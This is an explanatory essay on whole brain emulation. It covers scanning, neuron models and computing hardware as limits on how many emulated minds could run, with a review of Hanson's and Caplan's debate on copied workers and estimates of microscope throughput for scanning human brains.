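# Brain scanners and computing hardware as limits on the number and control of brain emulations

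## Brain emulation and the inputs it needs

A brain emulation is a software model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Making one would require preserving the brain, imaging it in fine detail, working out from the images how its neurons connect, and running the resulting model on computers. Nobody has done this for a human or a mouse. If it becomes possible, the first emulation of a person will require a large and costly scanning effort, but each further copy will need only computer hardware.

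Suppose a laboratory has scanned one engineer. An equipment company owns the microscopes that imaged her brain, an investor owns the resulting file, and a cloud company owns the data centre where a thousand copies of her are working. If the equipment company locked its microscopes away, the thousand copies would keep running. The cloud company could switch them all off, but without another file it could not offer its customers a second engineer with different skills. A disloyal employee could copy the investor's entire file. Which of these holdings would limit the number of emulated minds, and for how long? Would the owner profit from the shortage, and would ownership bring control over the minds themselves?

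### What counts as an emulation

The term comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run the programs of another by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, apply it to brains. On their usage a simulation matches the outward results of a system, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes behind those results, at some chosen level of detail. They give a formal version as well. Treat the brain as a system with a state x that changes from one moment to the next under a rule f, given inputs I, and with outputs O that depend on the state through a rule g:

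x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that gets the right outputs only through a well-chosen G is not an emulation. Probably no model of a brain could pass a strict version of this test, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the original brain might have taken.

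*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same distinction applies to the project described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), which plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The imaging methods, MRI and magnetoencephalography, do not resolve single neurons, so the twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions. Building it also does not require the equipment for scanning a preserved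 brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom rank emulations by how fully they succeed, and the step from "species generic" to "individual" emulation matters a good deal for the engineer's case. A species generic emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn, but it does not reproduce any particular person. An individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of the scan subject, the person whose brain was scanned, so who the subject was matters only for this kind of emulation.

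### From a preserved brain to a running copy

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure. They then either cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick for an electron microscope, or soak it in a polymer that swells and enlarges the tissue up to twenty times. Expansion lets ordinary light microscopes see synapses, the junctions between neurons, and lets researchers stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Strictly speaking, only the imaging is the scan, and the speed of the microscopes determines how many brains a given number of them could image in a year.

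Software has to turn the images into a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, by aligning the images, following each neuron from one image to the next and finding the synapses. Tracing programs make errors by breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two into one, and people have had to find and repair these errors by hand. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says this proofreading takes 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron, and that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts it by a factor of about 80. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, is trying to prevent the errors by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels.

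The processed data make up the scan file, from which a computer can start an emulation. Starting one also requires a neuron model, the rules for how neurons and synapses respond and change. The operator must also supply chips, some kind of simulated body, and surroundings for the body to act in. The template is the scanned person's mind in the state from which the operator starts copies. Each running instance is a copy, and from its first moment it gathers experience that the other copies lack. A thousand copies of the engineer all start from one template, but after a week of different work they are a thousand somewhat different people.

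### Three inputs, paid for at different times

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the necessary capabilities into scanning, translation and simulation. A slightly different division is more useful for questions of ownership, because translation includes two kinds of expense. Someone must trace and proofread every new brain, so that work belongs with scanning, but the same neuron model could be reused for many brains.

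| Input | When someone pays for it | Effect if supply stopped once emulations were running |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning, including reconstruction | Once per person | No new people; existing copies keep running |
| Neuron model | Once per species, if one model fits everybody | None, as long as operators keep a working version |
| Compute (processing power and memory) | For every hour that each copy runs | No growth; copies stop when their chips fail or the owner withdraws them |

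The neuron model gets the least attention in arguments about who would own emulations, and it is currently the input furthest from ready. A wiring map shows which neurons touch but not how strong a synapse is or how easily a cell fires, and many different settings of those quantities fit the same map. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose training a machine-learning system to fill this gap. Researchers would stimulate a piece of tissue, record how its synapses and cells respond, then image the same piece with its molecules labelled. After enough pairs of recordings and images, covering hundreds of types and states of synapse and cell, the system could predict behaviour from structure alone. Most of the expense would come at the start, because the trained system could work on any suitable map without new recordings.

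This argument for treating the neuron model as a cost per species depends on paired recordings that, according to Kording and colleagues, no one has at the necessary scale. They suggest testing the approach on the retina first, because the programme could not succeed if it failed there. They also expect difficulty in transferring a trained system from one method of tissue preparation to another. If the model had to be recalibrated for each person, part of its cost would move to the scanning row of the table.

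Sandberg and Bostrom observe that extra funding can expand scanning facilities and computer centres fairly easily, but does less to close gaps in neuroscience. Until researchers close those gaps, a brain scan can be stored but not run as an emulation, and neither scanners nor computing hardware is the limiting factor.

### When an input is a chokepoint

An input is a chokepoint if it is necessary, scarce and hard to replace, and if so few parties hold it that they can refuse it to others. Being necessary is not enough, since many necessary inputs give no one power over the product.

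The extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips meet all four conditions. Makers of leading-edge chips depend on them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them, and it ships dozens a year. Older machines are a poor substitute because they can do only part of the job, at higher cost and with more faulty chips. The Dutch government has shown that refusal works in practice by withholding export licences for these machines from Chinese buyers since 2019. If a second firm in another country sold an equivalent machine, the first three conditions could still hold, but refusal would only send customers to the other firm.

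The example also shows that controlling how something is made does not automatically give control over what has already been made. A finished chip keeps working whatever ASML later decides. Roughly the same is true of a scan file and the microscope that produced it, but unlike a chip, a scan file can be duplicated by copying its data.

All three inputs to emulation are necessary, so each meets at least the first condition. The neuron model may or may not meet the other conditions. A company that kept the only working version secret would control whether anyone else could use their scan files to run emulations. But Kording and colleagues want the model to be a community resource, and a published model would not be scarce.

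### The field in late 2026

Complete maps exist only for very small nervous systems. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus had worked towards it for a decade. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and it follows earlier maps of female flies. It is free to download, so people can use it without a microscope. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers promptly had it running the video game Doom.

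This is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so none has a complete connectome yet. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. For humans, they list a piece of similar size, in which proofreaders had finished 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

People disagree about whether anyone has emulated even a fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. In the announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), put its "behavior accuracy" at 91%. Andregg also concluded that the wiring carries much of the information and the neuron model matters less. If that were right, the neuron model, which is the least developed of the three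 inputs, would be easy to supply.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives less support to that conclusion. It describes a brain model with about 140,000 very simple neurons, which add up their inputs, leak charge and fire at a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds in signals from the simulated senses and reads the activity of a few neurons that send commands to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 such neurons. Those readings steer walking routines that engineers had already trained to imitate flies, and the team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The model cannot learn, and it largely leaves out hunger and hormones.

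The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, rejects the word "upload" altogether. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* mainly objects that the body model produces the impressive behaviour, with the brain model acting as a switch. With such a body, even a random signal could produce what looks like fly behaviour. A proper test would compare activity inside the model with activity inside living flies, and check whether the model holds anything that a particular fly had learned.

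The foundation is right under the 2008 definition. There is some evidence for the underlying brain model. Schons reports that it matched recordings from real flies during feeding reasonably well, but only after its makers had silenced most of the virtual brain. The demonstration added a body but did not provide a new check on the internal dynamics. Eon Systems itself warns against reading the result as proof that structure alone is enough.

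Work on emulating human brains is much less advanced. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but they extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The run tested computing capacity, and the scan was about a million times too coarse to show a single cell.

Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, gives the most specific forecast. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which would push the human date to almost the end of the century. Schons also seems to expect prices to fall, because a separate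 estimate by Schons, scaled up from the mouse at current equipment costs, comes to about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it reports on the same project, so it is not an independent forecast.

Emulations of a specific person, like the engineer's thousand copies, would probably come later still. Schons expects researchers to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage, so the first emulations would be generic and would not preserve anyone's personality. A generic emulation could still be copied without limit, but there would be no single scanned person to pay.

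AI systems already do much of the work once imagined for emulations, including programming and research, without any need for brain scans. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. An employer who only wants the work done has little reason to wait for copies of the engineer, unless they turn out cheaper to run than the AI systems competing for the same chips. The remaining demand for emulations comes from people who want their own minds to outlive their bodies, and from laboratories that could use a faithful working brain to study disease.

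## The number of people scanned and the number of copies running

A thousand copies of one engineer could count as a thousand minds or as one. An employer who wants to know how much work they can do needs to count every copy, and computing hardware limits how many can run. Anyone asking how many different people the emulated population contains needs to count the engineer only once, and scanning limits that number.

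If operators use all the hardware they have, the number of copies running is

N = K / (k × v)

where K is the available compute, k is the compute that one emulation needs at human speed, and v is the speed of the copies as a multiple of human speed. Hardware that can run 1,000 copies at human speed could instead run 100 copies at ten times human speed, or 10,000 at a tenth. If the copies run at different speeds, the operator adds up k × v for each of them, and the total cannot exceed K.

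The number of usable scans, S, does not appear in the formula, but it limits D, the number of different people among the running copies. D cannot be larger than either S or N. If there is at least one usable scan, compute limits how many copies can run. Without a scan, no copies can run, however many chips there are.

The formula assumes that running costs rise in proportion to speed. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, the fullest attempt so far to work out the economics of emulations, expects this to hold for speeds up to at least a million times faster or slower than human speed. This seems less certain for slow copies, because a copy slowed a thousandfold still has a whole brain's state to store. Its memory costs would fall in proportion to its speed only if the operator could keep that state in cheaper storage between moments of activity.

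### Four populations

A world with one usable scan and enough hardware for a billion copies at human speed could run a billion emulations, all of the same person. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* describes a smaller case, in which Google fills a thousand programming vacancies with copies of one very good programmer. Some copies might become managers or learn another trade, but all of them would have the same childhood and native talents. In the billion-copy world, more chips would only allow more copies of the same person, and more scanners would not raise the total number of copies unless someone also bought more chips.

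If there are a million scan files but only enough hardware to run 1,000 copies at human speed, hardware is the limit. The operator could run 1,000 people at that speed and leave the other 999,000 in storage. Or the operator could run everyone at a thousandth of human speed, and each person would experience a little under nine hours per calendar year. Another scanner would add more files but no capacity to run them.

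A file that nobody runs adds nothing to N or D. It needs storage but no processing, and it has no experiences and does no work. Counting files as minds would give absurd totals, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy of themselves every five minutes of subjective time. That would leave about 105,000 files per emulation for each subjective year. A stored scan of a new person does raise the limit on variety, though, if somebody later finds the hardware to run it.

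The number of copies that a given amount of hardware can run depends on their speed. One copy of the engineer at a thousand times human speed uses as much hardware as a thousand copies at human speed, and does as many hours of thinking in a day. The fast copy would be much better at a long problem in which each step depends on the one before, and she would remember all of it, while the slower copies could attend a thousand meetings at once. Hanson puts the typical emulation at around a thousand times human speed, so hardware for a trillion human-speed copies would run only a billion emulations at that speed. He also thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible, which would come close to allocating votes by hardware.

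A large population of emulations can cost very little if they run slowly. Slate Star Codex describes an emulation with $10 in savings, in a world where a year at human speed costs $100. At a thousandth of that speed, a year costs ten cents, which the savings would cover indefinitely if held in a bond paying 1%. The emulation would experience about one week every twenty years. The hardware that runs one emulation at human speed could run a thousand at this speed, so the number of emulations means little unless their speed is also given.

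### From one contract lawyer to a thousand templates

These limits set the maximum number of different people who could be in the population. Hanson has argued for over thirty years that far fewer would matter economically, because a few people would be copied a huge number of times and most people hardly at all.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) assumes that designing an artificial intelligence from scratch proves so hard that engineers learn to copy brains first, so human minds are still worth hiring. In its example, one upload, the article's word for an emulation, is a contract lawyer who does not mind whether there are more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would have to start over.

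She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy could start life owing the price of its own hardware and still be glad to exist, so she could fund it with a loan instead of a gift.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer pushes the wage down a little, and the copying stops only when pay reaches the lowest level that any such lawyer would accept. Most emulations could refuse to take part without changing the outcome, because Hanson's argument requires only a few who accept the reasoning, provided they are too many to conspire to keep wages up. The profession ends up larger than before, many of its former members have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract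 lawyers are copies of one woman. The same would happen more slowly in trades where no emulation has any training, since copies could borrow money to learn them whenever the pay justified it.

Two easily missed premises are that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. Hanson states both in a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016). Emulated lawyers who formed a guild and stayed united could keep both their wages and their variety.

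Employers have good reason to use copies of the most productive lawyer rather than of a hundred different lawyers, because every copy needs about the same hardware. Hanson estimates how much people differ in productivity in *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that he drafted for the paperback edition. If ability at some task is normally distributed across 10 billion people, the best of them is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Using the spread of wages as a guide to productivity, he estimates that the best person is four to five times as productive as the median, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. The same assumptions put the thousandth-best person about a quarter below the best. In a market where pay barely exceeds the cost of hardware, copies of the thousandth-best person could hardly compete, but copies of the second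 best might overcome their 3% disadvantage.

Large groups of copies would have other advantages. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job has to cover the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies. The training cost per copy is therefore much lower for a template with a million copies in a trade than for one with ten. In another Overcoming Bias post, he adds that people may prefer to deal with familiar types, and he expects a few templates to dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each kind of product.

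Hanson has given different figures for how many people most emulations would be copied from. In the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, he writes that most would be copies of "the thousand humans best suited for em jobs", where "em" is his abbreviation for an emulation. The smaller figure that people often repeat comes from other sources, such as an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where Hanson says "a few hundred humans". Either number is about the population of a farming village, while the book describes many billions of copies and perhaps trillions.

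Hanson separately says that wages fall close to hardware costs once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. These would be the first 1,000 people scanned, a different group from the 1,000 best suited to the work. Finding the best-suited 1,000 would take either many more scans or very good tests of living candidates.

### When scans themselves are scarce

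The lawyer's story holds whatever a scan costs. If scanning were free and everyone on Earth had a file, employers would still want copies of the best lawyer they could find, and most of the other files would stay in storage. Hanson's few templates are the workers who win a competition to be copied, and scanning more people would not increase the number of winners.

But templates could also be few because hardly anybody has been scanned. According to the 1994 article, copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job if making the first model of a brain costs far more than copying it, or if hardware is so cheap that even the earliest emulations run very fast. Sandberg has described such scenarios, in which scanning is the last necessary technology to mature.

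Whether scans are scarce or competition has eliminated most templates, the result could look the same from outside, with billions of workers copied from a handful of people. Cheaper scanners would reveal the difference. If scans are scarce, each new scanner adds people whom employers want to copy. If competition is the cause, most new scans go unused, though occasionally one proves better than an existing template and replaces it.

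The people copied would differ too. In a shortage, employers have to use whoever has been scanned. Hanson suggests that if permission to dissect their brains were easier to get, many of the first might be cryonics patients, people preserved at very low temperatures after death in the hope of later revival. On the productivity assumptions above, the best of 1,000 people chosen at random would be only about twice as productive as the median person, or roughly half as productive as the best person in the world, and employers would lose that output with every copy. Investors would presumably not choose scan subjects at random, but the early scans destroy the brain, so a brilliant lawyer in mid-career would have a lot to lose by volunteering.

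A short-lived shortage of scanners could affect who makes up the emulation population long after scanning had become cheap. Hanson points out that the first emulations would have more experience and lower costs than later arrivals, and that employers would already know what the first ones could do. A better lawyer scanned ten years later might find every position taken by copies of a good one.

### Whether employers would choose the docile

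Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepts that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, but disagrees about who would be in it. In his review of the book for Econlib, he asks why most emulations would not be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint.

Caplan gave his reasons in a later Econlib post. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Unless law or morality prevented it, self-interest would guide those decisions, and slavery would be an option. To find out exactly what a template was capable of, employers could make a few dozen copies and give them life-or-death incentives to excel. They could then hold every later copy to that standard. Docile copies would be more profitable because, as Caplan says in another Econlib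 post, owners of docile slaves do not have to spend resources frightening them into compliance.

Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, another Overcoming Bias post, that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work, and that employers who need creativity, careful thought or persuasion mostly use other motives. He thinks the few hundred most productive people alive today are the best guide to emulations, and that fear of pain does not drive these people. He grants that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than present workers. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he challenges Caplan to name any highly productive workers who are robot-like in Caplan's sense, and complains that Caplan has cited no research to support the claim.

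Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that, because the first scans would kill the subject, either the first people scanned expect their copies to be treated decently or somebody kills them against their will. This is a good reply about the first scans, but it gives less assurance about how the copies will be treated afterwards, because a dead subject cannot enforce a promise and may have misjudged how an owner would behave.

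Neither side has the evidence to settle the question of motivation. Caplan is right that studies of free employees reveal little about workers who cannot leave, since free employees would resign if their employer hurt them. But his example of fear producing first-rate work, Stalin's nuclear scientists, is a single case, and he concedes that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive.

The dispute matters a great deal for what life in such a world would be like, but much less for the number of templates, because selecting for obedience as well as ability narrows the field further. But Caplan's version requires plentiful scans. Employers can run his trial, which uses a few dozen copies, only on someone they have already scanned, so to find a person who is both brilliant and meek they would have to scan many candidates or test them thoroughly beforehand. If only a few dozen scans existed,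 employers would have to accept the temperaments of the people scanned.

### The use of different minds

A firm staffed by copies of one person may also perform worse. A thousand copies of one auditor would tend to overlook the same fraud, and a research group of copies of one physicist would probably try similar ideas. Hanson partly agreed in 1994, writing that a large family of copies might be at a disadvantage in trades that especially value creativity. But he expected standardisation to be an advantage in contract law and many other trades, because clients would know what they were getting and a template could build a reputation.

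Hanson also expected copies to differ more than one might think, because someone with a million near-duplicates has a strong incentive to be different. He compares them to identical twins, who he says differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Training would add to the differences, since copies of the engineer could spend years in different fields before working together, though none of this would give them a talent she lacked when she was scanned.

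In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's work teams combine members who are similar in age and social background but have different sources of information and styles of thinking. Each team therefore needs several templates, but the whole economy does not obviously need more than a thousand, because the same few hundred people could appear in millions of different combinations. The value of variety is thus a good argument against using a single template for everything, but a weaker one against Hanson's forecast. How much weaker depends on how quickly the benefit of adding another kind of mind declines, which nobody has measured for a workforce of copies.

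### People who want to be scanned anyway

Besides employers, people who hope to escape death would pay for scans. Hanson told Horgan that he was too old to have a chance of founding a successful line of copies, but would still like to see the emulated world and have a better chance at immortality. Plenty of others might feel the same. A post on the blog Cold Takes notes that popular culture tends to focus on this use of the technology, though its author thinks escaping death matters much less than the effects of copying people and speeding them up.

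Demand of this kind could raise the number of people scanned far above a thousand while hardly affecting Hanson's forecast, which is about the share of copies. Suppose a thousand people each have a billion copies at work, and another million people each pay to keep one copy of themselves running. Those million would be 99.9% of the people with running copies, but their copies would be only about one in a million of the total. If their copies ran at a thousandth of human speed, together they would need only as much hardware as 1,000 ordinary workers.

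The balance changes if the first premise of the lawyer's story is false. *The Age of Em* assumes that other forms of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. That assumption looks much weaker than it did in 2016, given what AI systems can already do. If AI systems can do the contract lawyer's work and are cheaper to run than emulations, lenders have no reason to finance even a second copy of the lawyer.

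That would leave mainly the people who had themselves scanned for their own sake. Some might still make extra copies for company. In 1994 Hanson thought it hard to predict whether emulations would value having copies more or less than people now value having children. But if most were content with one running copy of themselves, the number of emulations running would be nearly the same as the number of people scanned, and each new emulation would need a new scan as well as hardware. A shortage of scanners would then limit how many emulations were running, even if some hardware were unused.

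## How many brains could be scanned

Somebody has to image each brain before it can be emulated, whether employers want a thousand templates or a million people want to outlive their bodies. The number of brains that can be scanned each year depends on the size of the brain, the detail a scan must capture and the volume one microscope can cover. The volume per microscope is by far the most uncertain. Estimates for one human brain range from 16,000 to 3.6 million microscope-years, where a microscope-year is the imaging one microscope does in a year of continuous work. The low estimate depends on a combination of techniques that nobody has yet made to work.

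### The detail a scan needs

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. The hardest parts for tracing software to follow are the thinnest axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) and the narrow necks of dendritic spines (the small knobs where many synapses sit). Some of these are about 50 nanometres across. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects less than 200 to 300 nanometres apart, so a bundle of such axons would blur together. If the software loses track of an axon, it also misses every synapse further along.

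*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) assumes that tracing requires voxels (three-dimensional pixels) less than 18 nanometres on each side, or less than 13 nanometres wide and 46 deep. An 18-nanometre voxel gives only two or three samples across a 50-nanometre axon, while a 10-nanometre voxel gives five. Halving the length of every side multiplies the number of voxels needed to image a brain by eight.

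At 18 nanometres and one byte per voxel, the raw images of a human brain would fill about 206 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Collins and colleagues estimate that enough hard disks to store them would cost about $2.3 billion, compared with less than $1 million for a mouse brain. Laboratories might avoid most of that cost by compressing the images as they arrive. One recent program compressed electron microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making them much harder to trace.

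No method can capture this detail in a living brain. The best MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, which is several thousand times too coarse, and light microscopes lose sharpness about a millimetre below the surface.

### Electron microscopy

Electron microscopes can easily resolve details a few nanometres across. Technicians usually first stain the brain with heavy metals and cut it into sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick. This method produced the fly maps and every other complete connectome so far.

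The largest pieces of mammalian brain reconstructed so far are cubic-millimetre samples of mouse and human cortex. One team imaged the mouse sample in six months with six second-hand microscopes, which cost about $250,000 each after modification. Another imaged the human sample in 326 days with a single $4 million instrument that scans with 61 electron beams at once. Collins and colleagues calculate that, at those speeds, imaging a whole human brain would take 3.6 million years on one of the cheaper microscopes or 1.05 million years on the 61-beam instrument.

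A newer design at Princeton saves time by steering the beam across nine patches of tissue before the stage moves. Its builders project that four of these microscopes, at about $500,000 each, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days while running 65% of the time. Collins and colleagues convert this design's speed into 333,333 microscope-years for a human brain, which seems to assume the microscopes never stop. At 65% running time, one microscope would take nearly 490,000 years to scan a human brain.

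Cutting the sections also takes time. GridTape, an automated system that collects them on a tape, has handled over 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre. That is 0.16 cubic millimetres of brain a day, so one machine would need 8.6 years for a mouse brain and about 20,500 years for a human brain. Larger sections would speed this up, and other groups have reliably cut sections nine times that area. But a lost or folded section can interrupt every neuron that passes through it.

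Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and how large it is, but not which receptor proteins it contains. If the neuron model that Kording and colleagues propose needs molecular labels, a laboratory could spend years imaging someone's brain this way and produce a scan that no one can run.

American funders are paying for scans of larger brain volumes and for faster machines. HigherGov, a database of government grants and contracts, lists a project to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole, with multibeam microscopes. Schons describes a wider National Institutes of Health programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

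A researcher quoted in the University of Chicago's *UChicago part of cross-Chicago university collaboration to map the brain* thinks present microscopes face "hard limits" on speed. With a $4.8 million grant, his team is adapting photoemission electron microscopy, which uses light to knock electrons out of a whole patch of tissue at once instead of scanning a beam across it. Imaging a mouse brain with existing technology could take up to 60 years, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain*. That presumably assumes few microscopes, since Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 microscopes of the Princeton design could do it in about eight months.

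### Expansion microscopy

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, the most complete demonstration of expansion microscopy for tracing neurons. The team pumped fixative through the blood vessels of mice, sliced the brains and bonded the proteins in them to a gel that swells in water. Heat and chemicals then loosened the tissue so that it could stretch with the gel. A second swelling gel brought the tissue to about 16 times its original width. The team's light microscope could separate points about 280 nanometres apart in the swollen sample. That corresponds to roughly 20 nanometres in the original brain, or about 50 nanometres along the microscope's line of sight.

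A standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a piece that had measured just under a thousandth of a cubic millimetre before expansion. At that speed, it would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres in a full year. That is slightly more than the $4 million electron microscope imaged, and the standard microscope costs a few hundred thousand dollars. A human brain would still take roughly 900,000 microscope-years.

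The sample was also about a thousand times smaller than the largest electron microscope volumes, and the method has had much less testing. Tavakoli and colleagues asked two people to trace 37 stretches of axon whose true paths were known from a separate fluorescent label. The tracers took a wrong turn in one stretch, which works out to about 1.1 errors per millimetre. In a similar test, they found 90% of the spines. At that error rate, they would probably lose track of an axon several centimetres long many times. But the test covered less than a millimetre of axon, too little to be confident in the rate.

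Sixteenfold expansion in every direction would turn a 1.2-litre human brain into nearly 5,000 litres of gel. At 24-fold, the greatest expansion that Collins and colleagues consider, the brain could be over 3.5 metres long. Technicians would have to cut it up before or after swelling, and every cut might destroy part of some connections. Collins and colleagues nevertheless expect a fast expansion pipeline fairly soon. Two of the three have a stake in the field, since Huffman works at E11 Bio and Koene at the Carboncopies Foundation.

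Tavakoli and colleagues also stained particular synaptic proteins in the same tissue and imaged them at the same resolution as the cells. However, the images show only the stained proteins. Researchers can see four to six in one round of staining and perhaps 20 over several. Schons warns that an accurate neuron model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

E11 Bio's coloured protein labels, called barcodes, would let software match two fragments of a neuron even when the tissue between them is damaged. But the neurons have to make these proteins themselves, from genes that researchers deliver while the animal is alive. A person would therefore need gene therapy across the whole brain before dying, and nobody could add barcodes to a brain that was already preserved.

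### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so an X-ray microscope can image a block from many angles and compute its interior without the block being cut into thousands of sections. Recent work has reached a promising resolution, finer than 40 nanometres, but this is still coarser than the voxels Collins and colleagues ask for, and the pieces imaged were only tens of micrometres across.

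This kind of imaging needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building that produces very bright X-rays. At demonstrated speeds, scanning a human brain would take millions of years of beam time. The images also depend on heavy-metal stains, so they miss the same molecular information that electron microscope images miss. Zanichelli and colleagues describe X-ray microscopy as an emerging technology. If it became fast enough, it would remove the risk of losing thin sections, but scanning would depend on a few dozen large research facilities, most of them publicly funded.

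### From one mouse to one human

The best-known estimate for scanning a whole mouse brain comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. According to Schons, the trust's 2023 report estimated that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years of continuous running and cost $200 million to $300 million. No one has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution, although some later calculations treat the estimate as a completed scan. The summary of the report, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, recommends a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

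Scanning a mouse brain with twenty microscopes for five years takes 100 microscope-years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so at the same speed it would take 240,000 microscope-years, or about 190,000 if the mouse brain took four years instead of five. Both estimates assume microscopes over four times as fast as the 61-beam instrument was in practice.

The most optimistic estimate replaces the LICONN microscope with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin plane of tissue at a time and photograph the whole plane. Existing models record voxels about 56 times as fast as the LICONN microscope, which would reduce the 900,000 microscope-years to about 16,000. However, they reached that speed at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron. To trace every neuron at that speed, laboratories would have to expand the tissue much further, or fit sharper lenses without slowing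 the microscope.

| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope-year | Microscope-years per human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified second-hand electron microscopes | 0.33 | 3.6 million | Measured on 1 mm³ |
| 61-beam electron microscope | 1.1 | 1.05 million | Measured on 1 mm³ |
| LICONN with a standard light microscope | 1.3 | About 900,000 | Measured on 0.001 mm³ |
| Princeton electron microscope | 3.6 | 333,000 | Projected |
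| Wellcome's plan for a mouse | 5 | 240,000 | Estimated |
| LICONN with light-sheet optics | 75 | 16,000 | Not yet demonstrated |

The figure of 16,000 microscope-years is best read as an engineering target, and it covers only one round of imaging. If a neuron model needed data on 100 proteins and technicians could stain five per round, they would have to image the brain 20 times. Doing this at full resolution each time would take 320,000 microscope-years. That is more than Wellcome's plan implies for electron microscopes, though the images would contain far more information.

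### What a fleet could scan in a year

The number of brains a fleet can scan per year is its number of microscopes divided by the microscope-years that one brain needs. The prices and staff numbers below are for light-sheet microscopes at $175,000 to $250,000 each, about what existing models cost.

| Fleet | Brains scanned at 16,000 microscope-years each | At 240,000 | At 900,000 | Price of the fleet | Staff handling tissue |
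|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One every 16 years | One every 240 years | One every 900 years | $175–250 million | 60–125 |
| 16,000 | One a year | One every 15 years | One every 56 years | $2.8–4 billion | 1,000–2,000 |
| 160,000 | Ten a year | Two every three years | One every five or six years | $28–40 billion | 10,000–20,000 |

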